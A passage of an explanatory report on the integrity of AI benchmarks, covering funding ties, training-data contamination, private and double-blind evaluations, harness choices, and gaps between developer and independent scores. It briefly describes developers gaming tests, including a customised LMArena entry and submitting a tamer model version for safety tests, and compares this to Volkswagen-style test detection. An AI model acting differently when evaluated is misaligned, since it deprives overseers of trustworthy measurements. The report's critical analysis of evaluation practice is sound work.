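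OpenAI supplied the early copy, so a public test can still depend on a developer's goodwill for timing. However, Epoch's report was unflattering, describing AI breakthroughs on problems of this kind as "real but still fairly uncommon". OpenAI's launch table included the 97.6% on Tier 4 but left out the 3% on the Erdős test, even though Astra was the only model to solve anything on it.

### Who else owns the tests

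FrontierMath is unusual mainly because so much about its funding and ownership is now public. Most of the other organisations whose tests or rankings developers cite also do business with developers or compete with them.

| Maker | Tests or rankings | Business connection |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | FrontierMath | Has done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic |
| OpenAI | HealthBench, the tasks behind GDPval-AA | Competes with the other developers that report them |
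| Scale AI | SWE-bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam (with the Center for AI Safety) | Sells training data to developers; Meta bought a 49% stake in 2025 |
| Cursor | CursorBench | Buys developers' models and sells a coding model of its own |
| Cognition | FrontierCode | Buys developers' models and sells a coding agent that competes with theirs |
| Perplexity | DRACO | Buys developers' models for a search service that competes with theirs |
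| Artificial Analysis | Intelligence Index, GDPval-AA, AA-Briefcase | Sells analysis and private testing to AI companies |
| LMArena | Rankings from users' votes between two anonymous answers | Sells evaluations to developers |

The largest of these ties is Meta's purchase of nearly half of Scale AI's shares in June 2025, for about $14.3 billion. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left at the same time to lead Meta's AI work. Two of the best-known tests in Anthropic's system card therefore come from a company partly owned by a competitor.

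Meta's investment poses less practical danger than its size suggests. Anyone can download the main question sets for both tests, and Anthropic ran them itself, so Meta played no part in producing the scores. The stake would matter more for questions that Scale keeps private, or if Meta learned about a new test before its rivals did. Some of Scale's customers took the general risk seriously, and OpenAI wound down its data work with the company soon after the deal.

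Scale's ordinary business creates a different conflict of interest. A company that sells both tests and training data profits when a test exposes a weakness, because developers will then pay for data to fix it. It also knows better than anyone which data would raise the score. Besiroglu, who remains an adviser to Epoch, now helps lead Mechanize, which likewise builds both benchmarks and training data for AI developers, along with simulated workplaces.

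The same material can often be used for both training and testing. For example, a developer can use a simulated office with a set of tasks and an automatic grader thousands of times while training a model, or once at the end to test it. A seller can keep the training tasks separate from the test tasks, but readers of the final score have to trust that it did.

Cursor, Cognition and Perplexity have mixed incentives. They want reliable results, because choosing a bad model would hurt their products. But they also depend on model developers for models and early access while competing with them on products, so they have reasons both to please the developers and to embarrass them. Their tests are still useful, because few outsiders know as much about what customers do with a model. The results deserve the most caution when a company ranks its own model alongside its suppliers' models.

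When a developer writes a test that its rivals use, it can make its own products part of the procedure. OpenAI says its GPT-5.4 model is the intended grader for HealthBench Professional, so a competitor must either let an OpenAI model grade its answers or depart from the intended procedure, as Anthropic did.

Owning the test didn't guarantee OpenAI a win, though. When it applied its own procedure, Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5%. The difference is too small to mean much, but a company rigging the results wouldn't have published it. OpenAI influences the tests it writes more by choosing what to measure than by skewing the scores.

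Artificial Analysis and LMArena rank the models of companies that are also their potential customers. Some of their investors also have ties to AI developers. Friedman, who paid for the FrontierMath pilot, backed Artificial Analysis through a start-up programme and joined Meta in 2025. LMArena began as a university project at Berkeley and became a company that raised $100 million in 2025. One of the lead investors was Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that also owns shares in OpenAI.

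None of this shows that either company has changed a ranking for money. Both would lose most of their value if customers believed they had, which gives them a real reason not to. That risk is less of a deterrent to small favours, such as testing one developer's model sooner or fixing a problem with its harness first, because outsiders would rarely notice.

### Whether developers have to be the buyers

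Defenders of developer funding point to the expense. Hard tests need costly experts, and developers have the most use for the results. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, adds that raising scores is expensive but well understood, while creating meaningful tests for the best models is not well understood. Tests also become too easy quickly. FrontierMath went from almost impossible to almost solved in 22 months, so funders have to keep paying for new tests.

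Other funders could afford these sums, however. One rough outside estimate, based on Epoch's job advertisements, put the cost of the original FrontierMath at between $400,000 and $2 million. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists about $48 million in grants since 2022 from one philanthropic organisation, Coefficient Giving. Epoch received $4.1 million of that in April 2024, seven months before it announced FrontierMath. That money had other uses, and Epoch tried several funders before settling on OpenAI. But the Schmidt Sciences grant for Open Problems shows that a charity will sometimes pay for this kind of work.

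Charitable donors can also have ties to AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, who gave Epoch $600,000 in January 2025, led an early investment round in Anthropic. But a donor who gives general support has much less control over a particular test than OpenAI had over FrontierMath. The donor doesn't own the questions, see the answers or decide when Epoch may name its funder.

The main problem with the FrontierMath deal is the privileges it gave OpenAI, including exclusive access to the answers and a veto over disclosure. OpenAI could have learned how good its models were without either of these, by paying for the problems and having Epoch run the tests on request.

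Epoch's work for xAI in July 2025 came closer to that arrangement. xAI paid for an evaluation of its Grok 4 model and supplied computing credits. Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement, kept full editorial control and disclosed the payment beside the results. It published Grok 4's score of 2% on Tier 4, though the true figure may have been a little higher because network errors spoiled 8 of the 48 problems. Paying Epoch evidently doesn't guarantee a good score. OpenAI also got a bad one when Epoch measured the released o3 at 10%.

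It is harder to judge how repeat business affects Epoch AI's independence. OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath and bought the checking programs for Open Problems, and Epoch lists the 2026 audit of FrontierMath's errors among its work for OpenAI. The other large developers have also been customers, which makes Epoch less dependent on any one of them but no less dependent on the industry. Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, aiming to have more money if AI becomes very important.

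Epoch's stated policy is to work with partners who give it full editorial independence over anything it can publish, and to disclose sponsorship and data access. The policy addresses most of the complaints about FrontierMath, but it doesn't cover contract prices. Epoch discloses the size of nearly all its large donations but not of its contracts, so outsiders can't work out how much of its income it would lose by offending OpenAI.

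## Who can see the questions

OpenAI had most of FrontierMath's answers because it had paid for them. More often, a developer gets test questions without paying or trying, because they are on the web, where much of the text that models train on comes from. Running and grading the test carefully can't undo the resulting contamination.

### How questions reach a model

Test questions reach a model most directly when researchers publish them for others to use. A developer's web crawler copies the page, and the model trains on it. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites audits that found an overlap of more than 45% on question-answering tests. It also cites an experiment in which researchers hid answers in questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and GPT-4 supplied the missing answer 57% of the time. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues,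 2026) cites Schaeffer and colleagues (2026), who found that scores rise with the amount of leaked material and that larger models gain more from it.

Test material can remain in training data even after the test's own page is deleted, because people reword hard questions and post solutions elsewhere. Anthropic filtered the training data for Claude Opus 4.5, its November 2025 model, but still found reworded questions, official solutions and model-written answers from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition that developers use as a test.

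In one AIME question, about the divisors of 2025, the model made a mistake and got the fraction 27,903/32,768. The question asked for the sum of the numerator and denominator, which for that fraction is 60,671. The right fraction is 109/128, so the correct answer is 237. The model gave that answer despite its mistake, almost certainly because it had memorized the number.

A model can also benefit without seeing any of the test questions if its developer trains it on tasks built to resemble them. Some of this practice is legitimate. ARC-AGI-2, the grid-puzzle test, comes with 400 public training puzzles, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says are partly meant to show the format. OpenAI trained o3 on the public training puzzles of the earlier version, ARC-AGI-1. The model then scored 75.7% on puzzles that weren't public, while GPT-4o had scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1 earlier that year. François Chollet,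 a co-founder of ARC Prize, mentioned the training in the same sentence as the score, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2024), so readers could take it into account. A high score is weaker evidence of ability on other kinds of puzzle when the practice tasks closely resemble the test.

Testing a model can leak the questions. An outside tester normally reaches a commercial model through an API, which sends each question to the developer's computers. The developer could then store the questions and train its next model on them.

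A model with web access may find the answers during the test. When Anthropic ran Humanity's Last Exam on Claude Fable 5.1 with search tools, it blocked websites known to discuss the exam. It also had another Claude model read every transcript, and it marked answers wrong if Fable 5.1 had looked them up on such a site. Blocking doesn't catch everything, but the effect on scores can be small. After improving its detection, Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on the web-search test BrowseComp from 83.97% to 83.73%.

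### Why an honest developer may not know

Anthropic filtered Opus 4.5's training data in three ways. It removed documents that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a test. For tests with long questions, it cut the text into overlapping runs of 20 tokens and dropped any document that shared more than 40% of these runs with a test. It also searched for canary strings, unique strings of characters that some test makers put in their files so developers can find and exclude them. A forum post with one thoroughly reworded question and its answer would pass all three filters. Anthropic's staff then searched the data by hand and found little contamination for many tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, but did find the AIME material.

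Even new questions may overlap with a model's training data. The group MathArena writes new problems each month for its ArXivMath test, based on the summaries of recent mathematics papers. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on the 49 problems from June 2026, the same month the model's training data ended. Anthropic wrote that it hadn't checked whether the data included any of the summaries and couldn't rule out contamination.

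Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3% without tools, compared with 86.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of 49 problems, that lead is just over two problems, so a few memorized summaries could account for all of it. Anthropic deserves credit for the warning, but it published the score without searching the training data, which only it could have done.

A company can also lose track of which data it chose to train on. In the first version of the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic wrote that it had used only ARC-AGI-1's public training set. In a correction dated 24 November 2025, it disclosed that it had trained the model on a reshuffled mix of the public training set and the public test set. It also replaced a chart of the model's scores on the public test set with scores the ARC Prize Foundation reported on semi-private puzzles, which Anthropic had not trained on.

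The corrected scores are sound as far as anyone knows, but the model had been trained on more of the test's puzzles than Anthropic first reported. Outsiders therefore can't use the public test set to check this model, and they don't have the semi-private one. The original mistake looks honest, since Anthropic published the correction itself. If so, Anthropic's staff wrote the card without knowing what their colleagues had put into the training data.

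Secret tests are even harder to check for leaks. Only the developer has the training data and only the test's owner has the questions, so neither can compare the two. Outsiders can still look for indirect signs, such as a model completing a test question word for word. Trask and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence of leaks in about half of the 31 models they examined.

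### Five ways to guard the questions

Test makers have several ways to limit leaks, and each requires readers to trust someone.

| Type of test | Example | Who sees the questions | Whom readers have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | ARC-AGI-1's public test set | Everyone | The developer, to keep the questions and close copies out of training |
| Semi-private | 120 of ARC-AGI-2's puzzles | The owner, and any developer whose model takes the test through an API | The developer, to delete the questions it receives |
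| Fully private | Another 120 of ARC-AGI-2's puzzles | The owner | The owner, to write good questions and mark them fairly |
| Renewed monthly | ArXivMath | Everyone, once the month's set is out | The developer, to know when its training data ends, and the maintainer, to keep the difficulty steady |
| Held-out | The FrontierMath problems that Epoch AI kept from OpenAI | The owner, while the developer has the rest of the test | The owner, to hold back questions that are typical of the whole |

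ARC Prize tests commercial models on its semi-private puzzles and requires every developer to agree not to retain the data. *ARC Prize 2025* acknowledges that, despite these agreements, the puzzles "carry some risk of leakage" because they have passed through commercial APIs.

The fully private puzzles are for a public contest in which entrants hand over their software and the organisers run it. OpenAI and Anthropic won't hand over their models, so their models don't take this most secure version of the test. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize reported that the best verified score for a commercial model on ARC-AGI-2 was 37.6%, and the best score in the contest was 24%. The two scores come from different sets of puzzles, which are not protected in the same way.

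Wohnig and colleagues object that a private test gives its owner sole control over access, updates and scoring. Readers can't tell whether the questions are good, or whether they happen to suit one company's models. A test with regularly replaced questions avoids this problem, because outsiders can inspect each set after its release, but someone has to keep writing new questions. Wohnig and colleagues point out that LiveBench, a test with monthly updates, depends on one team's willingness to keep maintaining it.

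PeerBench, a proposed benchmark design, combines secret and published questions. The questions stay secret until the test, and in each round the organisers publish a fixed share of them and replace those with new ones. Before the test, the question writers also publish a hash of the questions, a short code computed from the text. Changing any word would change the code, so outsiders can later confirm that the published questions are the ones the models answered. This is probably the best compromise for an ordinary benchmark, although readers still have to take the current round's questions on trust. It's also expensive, since experts have to write new questions for as long as the test lasts.

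A held-out set costs less, but it has to be large to prove much. Suppose a company has 250 of a test's 300 questions, and the owner holds back the other 50. The company's new model scores 60% on the shared questions but only about 45% on the held-out ones. That looks like a leak. The standard error of the gap, which measures how far luck in the choice of questions typically moves it, is

√(0.60 × 0.40/250 + 0.45 × 0.55/50) ≈ 0.077

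or 7.7 points. The gap of 15 points is therefore only about two standard errors, and luck alone would produce one at least that large about one time in twenty. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small held-out set. With 200 held-out questions, the same gap would be more than three standard errors.

The owner can learn more by giving all 300 questions to a rival model whose developer has never seen any of them. If that model also does about 15 points worse on the held-out questions, they are probably just harder. The owner can fully use the held-out set only once, because after it sends those 50 questions through the company's API, they are no more secure than a semi-private set.

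### When both sides have secrets

An evaluator could avoid the API by running the model on its own computers, but the developer would then have to hand over the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights could use the model without paying or without its protections. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, call this conflict a mutual privacy problem. It exists when the model's owner and the evaluator each need something that the other wants to keep private.

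The first overlap might contain the weights or details of the training data. The second is less obvious, because a developer has no direct need to read the questions. But it may want to check that the testers are staying within agreed limits by monitoring what they send.

Evaluators have reasons for secrecy besides contamination. Questions about hacking or weapons can themselves be dangerous. A developer that knows a test's exact method can also improve its score without improving the model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's cars, whose software recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, then adjusted the emission controls. An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place, so it wouldn't need software to detect one.

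The usual protection is a developer's promise not to log the questions. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify such a promise, and they are unsure how often developers make one to outside evaluators.

Bucknall and colleagues also consider two arguments against secrecy. One is that the public should be able to judge whether a test is rigorous. They have some sympathy for this, and suggest that an independent body could accredit evaluators, or that only the most sensitive tests should stay secret. The other is that developers know their own models best and can help. After an early audit by METR, Anthropic said it could have helped METR find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about the method. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could tell the evaluator more about the model without learning the questions. Evaluators would have to spend some time rediscovering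 things the developer already knew, but they would keep more of their independence.

### Google DeepMind's double-blind test

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot evaluation in which neither the developer nor the evaluator had to show the other its secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary model of this class. An earlier trial in 2024, involving Anthropic and the British government's AI institute, put no real secrets at risk because it used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset.

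The 2026 pilot used a secure enclave, a computer that encrypts everything in its working memory, so even someone who opened the machine and read its memory chips would find only encrypted data. The processor creates a new key each time the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops.

Even with encryption, the software inside the enclave could copy the questions and send them out. Each party can therefore check which software is running through a process called attestation. The processor computes a hash of the software and signs it with a key that depends on secrets built into the chip. Each party can then check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compare the hash with that of the software it agreed to.

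After these checks, the developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in its prompts, both over encrypted connections. No code runs until both sides have approved it. The developer can hide parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The model then answers the prompts inside the enclave, the results go to the party both sides agreed on, and the enclave shuts down. The non-profit OpenMined wrote PySyft, the software that coordinates these steps.

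| | Google DeepMind | The evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | Hidden | Visible |
| The model's answers | Hidden | Visible |
| Model weights | Visible | Hidden |
| Code that runs the model | Visible | Partly visible |

Two evaluators, AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI is an auditing research institute whose staff include Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. It used prompts from AILuminate, a safety test by the industry consortium MLCommons. According to MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*, the test covers twelve kinds of hazard and has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones. AVERI took prompts on weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and its own staff judged the answers. The Singapore institute used its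 own secret prompts to look for content that would be harmful in Singapore.

Both tests measured behaviour, but the same method would work for a capability benchmark. Trask and colleagues don't report how the model scored, so the pilot is evidence about the method, not Gemini. The stakes for Google were also fairly low, since Flash Lite is a small model from an older generation than the Gemini 3.8 Flash in OpenAI's September table.

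The evaluators still had to trust Google a good deal. An enclave protects its users from the company that owns the computers, but here that company was Google, and the evaluators were trying to hide their prompts from it. Google would in theory need a chip manufacturer's help to defeat the encryption, but Trask and colleagues list several weaknesses. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the exact version of the operating system to check its hash. Google also couldn't rewrite all of the model's code to use only open-source functions, so some of the code was neither inspected nor on the approved list, and AVERI knew this when it went ahead.

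The pilot therefore protected the prompts well against accidental leaks, such as a log file ending up in later training data, but less well against deliberate cheating by Google. Accidental leaks are probably the bigger danger for most benchmarks, and an ordinary API offers no technical protection against them.

*Double Blind Evals* also has 30 authors, half of whom work at Google, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* thanks Google for early funding. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists Google, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as participants in its working group on AI risk. MLCommons' working groups defined AILuminate's hazards and the rules for what counts as a bad answer, so Google's staff could have known how the evaluators would mark the answers. They were much less likely to know the prompts,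 because these came from outside suppliers under confidentiality agreements and MLCommons did not share them widely with the group.

Larger models will be harder to test this way. The pilot needed only one Nvidia H100 chip, while the largest models must run on many machines at once. Encryption adds less than 5% to the computing work. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review caused the most delay. An enclave that blocks outgoing messages also can't run a test in which the model searches the web, as Fable 5.1 did for Humanity's Last Exam.

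The procedure also does not show that the model in the enclave is the one on sale. A developer could submit a more cautious version for a safety test, or a more capable one for a benchmark. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an identifier that reveals nothing else about the model, so that evaluators and customers can check that they are using the same version.

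## Who runs the test, changes it and grades it

Even when a test's questions are secret, the people who run it choose the harness, the model's effort, the time limit, the number of tries, and who or what grades the answers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 has enough detail to show how much some of these choices matter. In each row below, the model and the questions are the same and only one choice differs.

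| Choice | Test | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Chartography (reading specialised charts) | 42.6% with none | 86.2% with software and an image cropper |
| Effort | CursorBench | 68.0% at medium | 73.4% at maximum |
| Counting tries | Toolathlon (office and web tasks) | 73.1% if all three tries must succeed | 81.5% if one success is enough |
| Partial success | Legal Agent Benchmark | 19.1% of tasks with every requirement met | 90.8% of requirements met on average |
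| Length of answers | HealthBench Professional | 62.1% after a penalty for long answers | 74.2% without it |

All of these numbers are correct. A model that meets 91% of the requirements may satisfy a law firm that checks every document, but the 19% figure is more relevant to a firm that wants to send the work straight to clients.

Anthropic normally reports scores at maximum effort, but for FrontierCode it reported Fable 5.1's score at medium effort, where the model did best. That score was 63.6%, slightly behind Claude Fable 5. At high effort, the model made more changes to files outside the task, and FrontierCode fails any solution that includes such changes. Anthropic explained why the score falls at higher effort and charted the results at the other effort levels, so readers can see that it reported the best of several settings.

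The format of the material matters too. OfficeQA Pro, a test by the data company Databricks, consists of questions about old US Treasury bulletins. Claude Mythos 5 scored 67.1% when Anthropic supplied the bulletins as extracted text, while Fable 5, the more restricted version of the same model, scored 57.9% when Databricks supplied images of the pages. Anthropic warns that scores on this test depend heavily on the harness.

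### Changes to other people's tests

Anthropic also changed several outside tests before using them. Some changes repaired the tests, while others altered what they measured or who judged them.

Experts fixed ambiguities, gaps and typing errors for Anthropic in 31 of CritPt's 71 physics problems. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the model's answers with the known solutions. Using Claude as the grader is a fairly small worry, because each problem has one correct formula, number or short program. The rewriting is a bigger problem. Anthropic calls the result an internal version, so outsiders can't check whether the new wording only removed the ambiguity or also made the problems easier. They also can't compare the score with results on the original test.

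ProgramBench gives a model a finished program without its source code and asks it to write a new one that behaves the same way. Anthropic dropped 34 of the 200 tasks because the original program passed less than 90% of the hidden checks, which was a good reason, since even a perfect copy would have lost marks. Fable 5.1 scored 87.6% on the other 166. If it had scored 70% on the 34 dropped tasks, its average over all 200 would have been about 84.6%. That three-point difference wouldn't affect comparisons with other Claude models on the same 166 tasks, but it could easily reverse a close comparison with someone else's result on the full set.

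Anthropic used the same harness as ProgramBench's makers but removed their six-hour time limit. This changed what the test measures rather than fixing a fault in it. A score without the limit shows what the model can do when time doesn't matter, which is worth knowing, but it isn't directly comparable to a rival's score with the limit.

The change of judge matters most for DRACO, Perplexity's test of long research reports. A judge model checks each report against a list of requirements written by experts. The original judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, was no longer available, so Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic, the DRACO paper found that the choice of judge can move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the systems' ranking. Anthropic therefore warns readers not to compare its scores with the paper's. Anthropic had to replace the judge, but it could have chosen another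 company's model. The stable ranking is reassuring, though the paper has shown it only for the judges and systems it tested.

For GDP.pdf, Surge AI's test of how well models read professional documents, Anthropic replaced a Gemini judge with Claude Opus 4.7 without giving a reason. It also reported the average share of requirements met instead of the usual measure, the share of tasks with every requirement met. The two measures can give very different scores, as they do on the legal test.

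Other changes were easier to check. BenchCAD's instructions to the model mixed up all four camera positions in the test's pictures of machine parts. Anthropic corrected the mistake and BenchCAD adopted the correction, so everyone can now use it. For OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Anthropic sent the makers fixes for the set-up and grading.

Anthropic did not fix every fault that hurt its model. It says DeepSWE's hidden checks rejected some of Fable 5.1's valid solutions, but it reported the unadjusted score. On FrontierCode, an extra instruction to be brief reduced the unrequested edits, but Anthropic left that instruction out of the official run.

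### The shifting set-up of SWE-bench Verified

Comparing results over time is even harder when a company changes its set-up between releases. SWE-bench Verified has the best-documented history. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes one independent set-up, and the companies described their own when they released their models.

| Tester and model | Tasks used | Main settings |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | Command line, file editor and planning tool |
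| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 500 | No planning tool; reasoning off |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | Reasoning on; average of 25 tries |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 500 | Maximum reasoning effort; average of 5 tries |
| OpenAI, from o3-mini onwards | 477 | Average of 4 tries, where OpenAI gave details |
| Google, Gemini 3 | 500, apparently | Command line, file editor and submission tool; average of 10 tries |
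| Epoch AI | 484 | Its own harness, with a major upgrade in February 2026 |

These changes affect the score by different amounts. Averaging 25 tries instead of 5 makes the score steadier but doesn't push it up or down. Dropping 11 or 23 tasks can move it by only a few points. Turning on reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem in writing before it acts, can raise it a lot. The difference between Claude 4's score and Opus 4.6's therefore combines the effects of a better model and a better set-up.

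SWE-bench Verified is OpenAI's revision of SWE-bench, a test that academic researchers published in 2023. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the company used coding tests to judge how autonomously its models could act, and found that faulty tasks could make the models look less capable than they were. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500.

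OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found that 59.4% of the tasks still had serious faults.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the checks required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a working repair with a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the checks covered work that wasn't in the description. For example, the checks for a mathematics program covered three faults, only one of which was described.

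The audit found faults in about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole test. If a model could pass those only by luck or from memory, it could earn at most about 84% by skill. The record at the time was 80.9%, so further gains might have meant very little, especially since OpenAI also found that leading models, including its own, had memorised some of the answers.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro. Seven months later, its results table for GPT-6 Astra didn't include SWE-bench Pro either. The case against SWE-bench Verified is still strong, because OpenAI published examples that other engineers can check.

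### When a tester should adjust

It would therefore be a mistake to ban changes to outside tests. Broken questions make every model look less capable than it is, which is especially dangerous when the test is meant to detect a dangerous ability. A tester who can't repair the questions can sometimes correct the score instead. Epoch AI estimated that 40% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's Tier 4 had errors. When it combines results from different tests, it rescales scores from that version so that 60% counts as full marks and 30% becomes 50%. This is cruder than repairing the test, because it assumes that models fail all the faulty problems and that those problems are otherwise typical.

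A weak test set-up can also hide a model's ability. OpenAI's playbook for outside testers calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure". In one of its hacking exercises, GPT-5.5 did better with a harness that condensed earlier work so that the important parts stayed available during a long task. A tester whose harness lacked that feature would have underestimated the model.

The playbook's most useful advice is to choose the set-up according to the claim. To find out whether a model can do a task at all, evaluators should use the strongest realistic harness and budget. To find out which of two models is better, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use the same harness or the same small set of harnesses for both. A test of protections should use the strongest attack a realistic opponent could mount. OpenAI cites METR as a good example of a consistent comparison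 because METR retested models when it moved to new software.

By this standard, many rows in launch tables aren't controlled comparisons. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic compares Claude models running in its own coding agent, Claude Code, with GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's Codex. The comparison may still help a customer who would use each model with its maker's software, but it can't separate the model's ability from the software's. OpenAI wants testers to label such comparisons, and Anthropic names both coding agents in its text.

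OpenAI has an interest in the details of its advice. It suggests its own open-source Codex as a possible shared harness for coding tests, but a rival's model may be at a disadvantage in Codex if the rival trained it to work with other tools. OpenAI also asks outside testers to run OpenAI's models in Codex at least once, which is easier to justify because many of its customers use them that way.

### How often developers' scores hold up

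Several researchers have compared developers' scores with independent ones and found relatively little exaggeration. Epoch AI compared scores for eight models on the science test GPQA-Diamond and found no statistically significant differences.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
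| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch AI used another tester's figure that Mistral had endorsed. In the other seven rows, the developers' scores are higher by 1.1 points on average. Epoch AI's method could easily miss a bias of that size, because its margins of error allow for luck in which questions are on the test, even though most of that luck cancels out when both sides use the same questions. A small upward bias is therefore possible, but a large one isn't plausible on this test.

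A wider comparison found an even smaller gap. *How We Built This*, the methods page for the project "Close, But How Close?", describes how researchers matched developers' and independent scores for the same model and test, using data up to March 2026. Developers' scores were about 0.2 points higher on average. But only 15 tests had enough matched scores to be useful, and the project set aside extreme gaps as possible data errors. That could exclude some of the cases that matter most for judging whether developers' scores can be trusted.

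Coding agents have more complicated set-ups than multiple-choice tests, but Anthropic's figures for older models are still close to the public leaderboards.

| Test and model | Anthropic's score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Opus 5 | 52.3% | 51.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Fable 5 | 42.0% | 44.5% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science, Claude Opus 5 | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science, Claude Fable 5 | 24.7% | 21.4% |
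| Toolathlon, Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.7% | 71.6% |
| Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.9% | 76.2% |

On the two Terminal-Bench tests, Anthropic and the leaderboards both ran the models in Claude Code. The differences between their scores go in both directions and are what one would expect from chance. On Toolathlon, Anthropic traced the gap to the leaderboard counting runs as failures when its harness crashed or otherwise recorded nothing. This happened in 8 of 324 runs for Sonnet 5 and 11 for Opus 4.8, enough to account for most of the gap.

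An outside score can be less accurate than the developer's own. Epoch AI tested several open models through different hosting companies and got different scores for the same model. Some hosts cut answers short or refused requests when they were busy, and one ignored the effort setting. These problems were worse for newer models, which are the ones readers most want independent scores for. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service test between its own connection software and a standard alternative. Most of these faults lower a score, so a developer can honestly publish a higher score than an outside tester does.

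Large gaps between scores for the same model usually come from different test set-ups. *dQwen3.5* (2026), a report on a new family of language models, checks 18 scores that other developers had published. The median difference was about two points, but two coding scores differed by about 13 because the original developers had generated or processed the answers differently. OpenAI's score for o3 on FrontierMath differed from Epoch AI's by about 15 points, though according to Business Ghana, OpenAI's December results had included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's.

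Readers often can't tell why a model's published scores on the same test differ, because testers leave out basic settings. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 213 published results for GPT-5 and found that 95% lacked the randomness setting or the limit on answer length. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, GPT-5's published scores ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

Full records help, but they don't guarantee that a rerun will give an identical result. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) reran three models on 14 tests from HELM, a public collection of tests, and compared the answers one by one with the official records. It found mismatches in scores and questions, and traced one to software that had changed the order of the rows in the data.

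Most reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, don't retest every model under the same conditions, though doing so could avoid many of these problems. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 such reports and found that only eight had rerun the rival models under one set-up. Twenty-two had copied at least some of the rivals' scores from elsewhere, and only eight included any test that a third party had run.

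Independent scores also come weeks to months after release, according to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), and by then news outlets have already reported the developer's score and customers have used it to make decisions.

### Entering many models and publishing one

A developer can also influence a test that it doesn't run or grade, by choosing which model to enter. For example, when Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, the leaderboard based on users' votes, in an announcement quoted by the newsletter thezvi. The rating belonged to "an experimental chat version" that Meta hadn't released.

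LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental model tended to write longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then tested the public version, which AI News reported ranked below older models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

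In Meta's partial defence, the entry's name included the word "Experimental", and Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena didn't expressly forbid customised models. But customers could learn little from the high rating about the model they could download. Meta's own GPQA-Diamond score for Maverick was better evidence than LMArena's outside rating because Meta tested the downloadable model. That score was within three points of Epoch AI's.

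Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million LMArena votes and related records in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that Meta had tested 27 private models on the main leaderboard shortly before releasing Llama 4, plus 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had tested 10 private models in the same period, the start-up Reka had tested one, and academic laboratories had tested none. Developers didn't have to publish the scores of the versions they abandoned.

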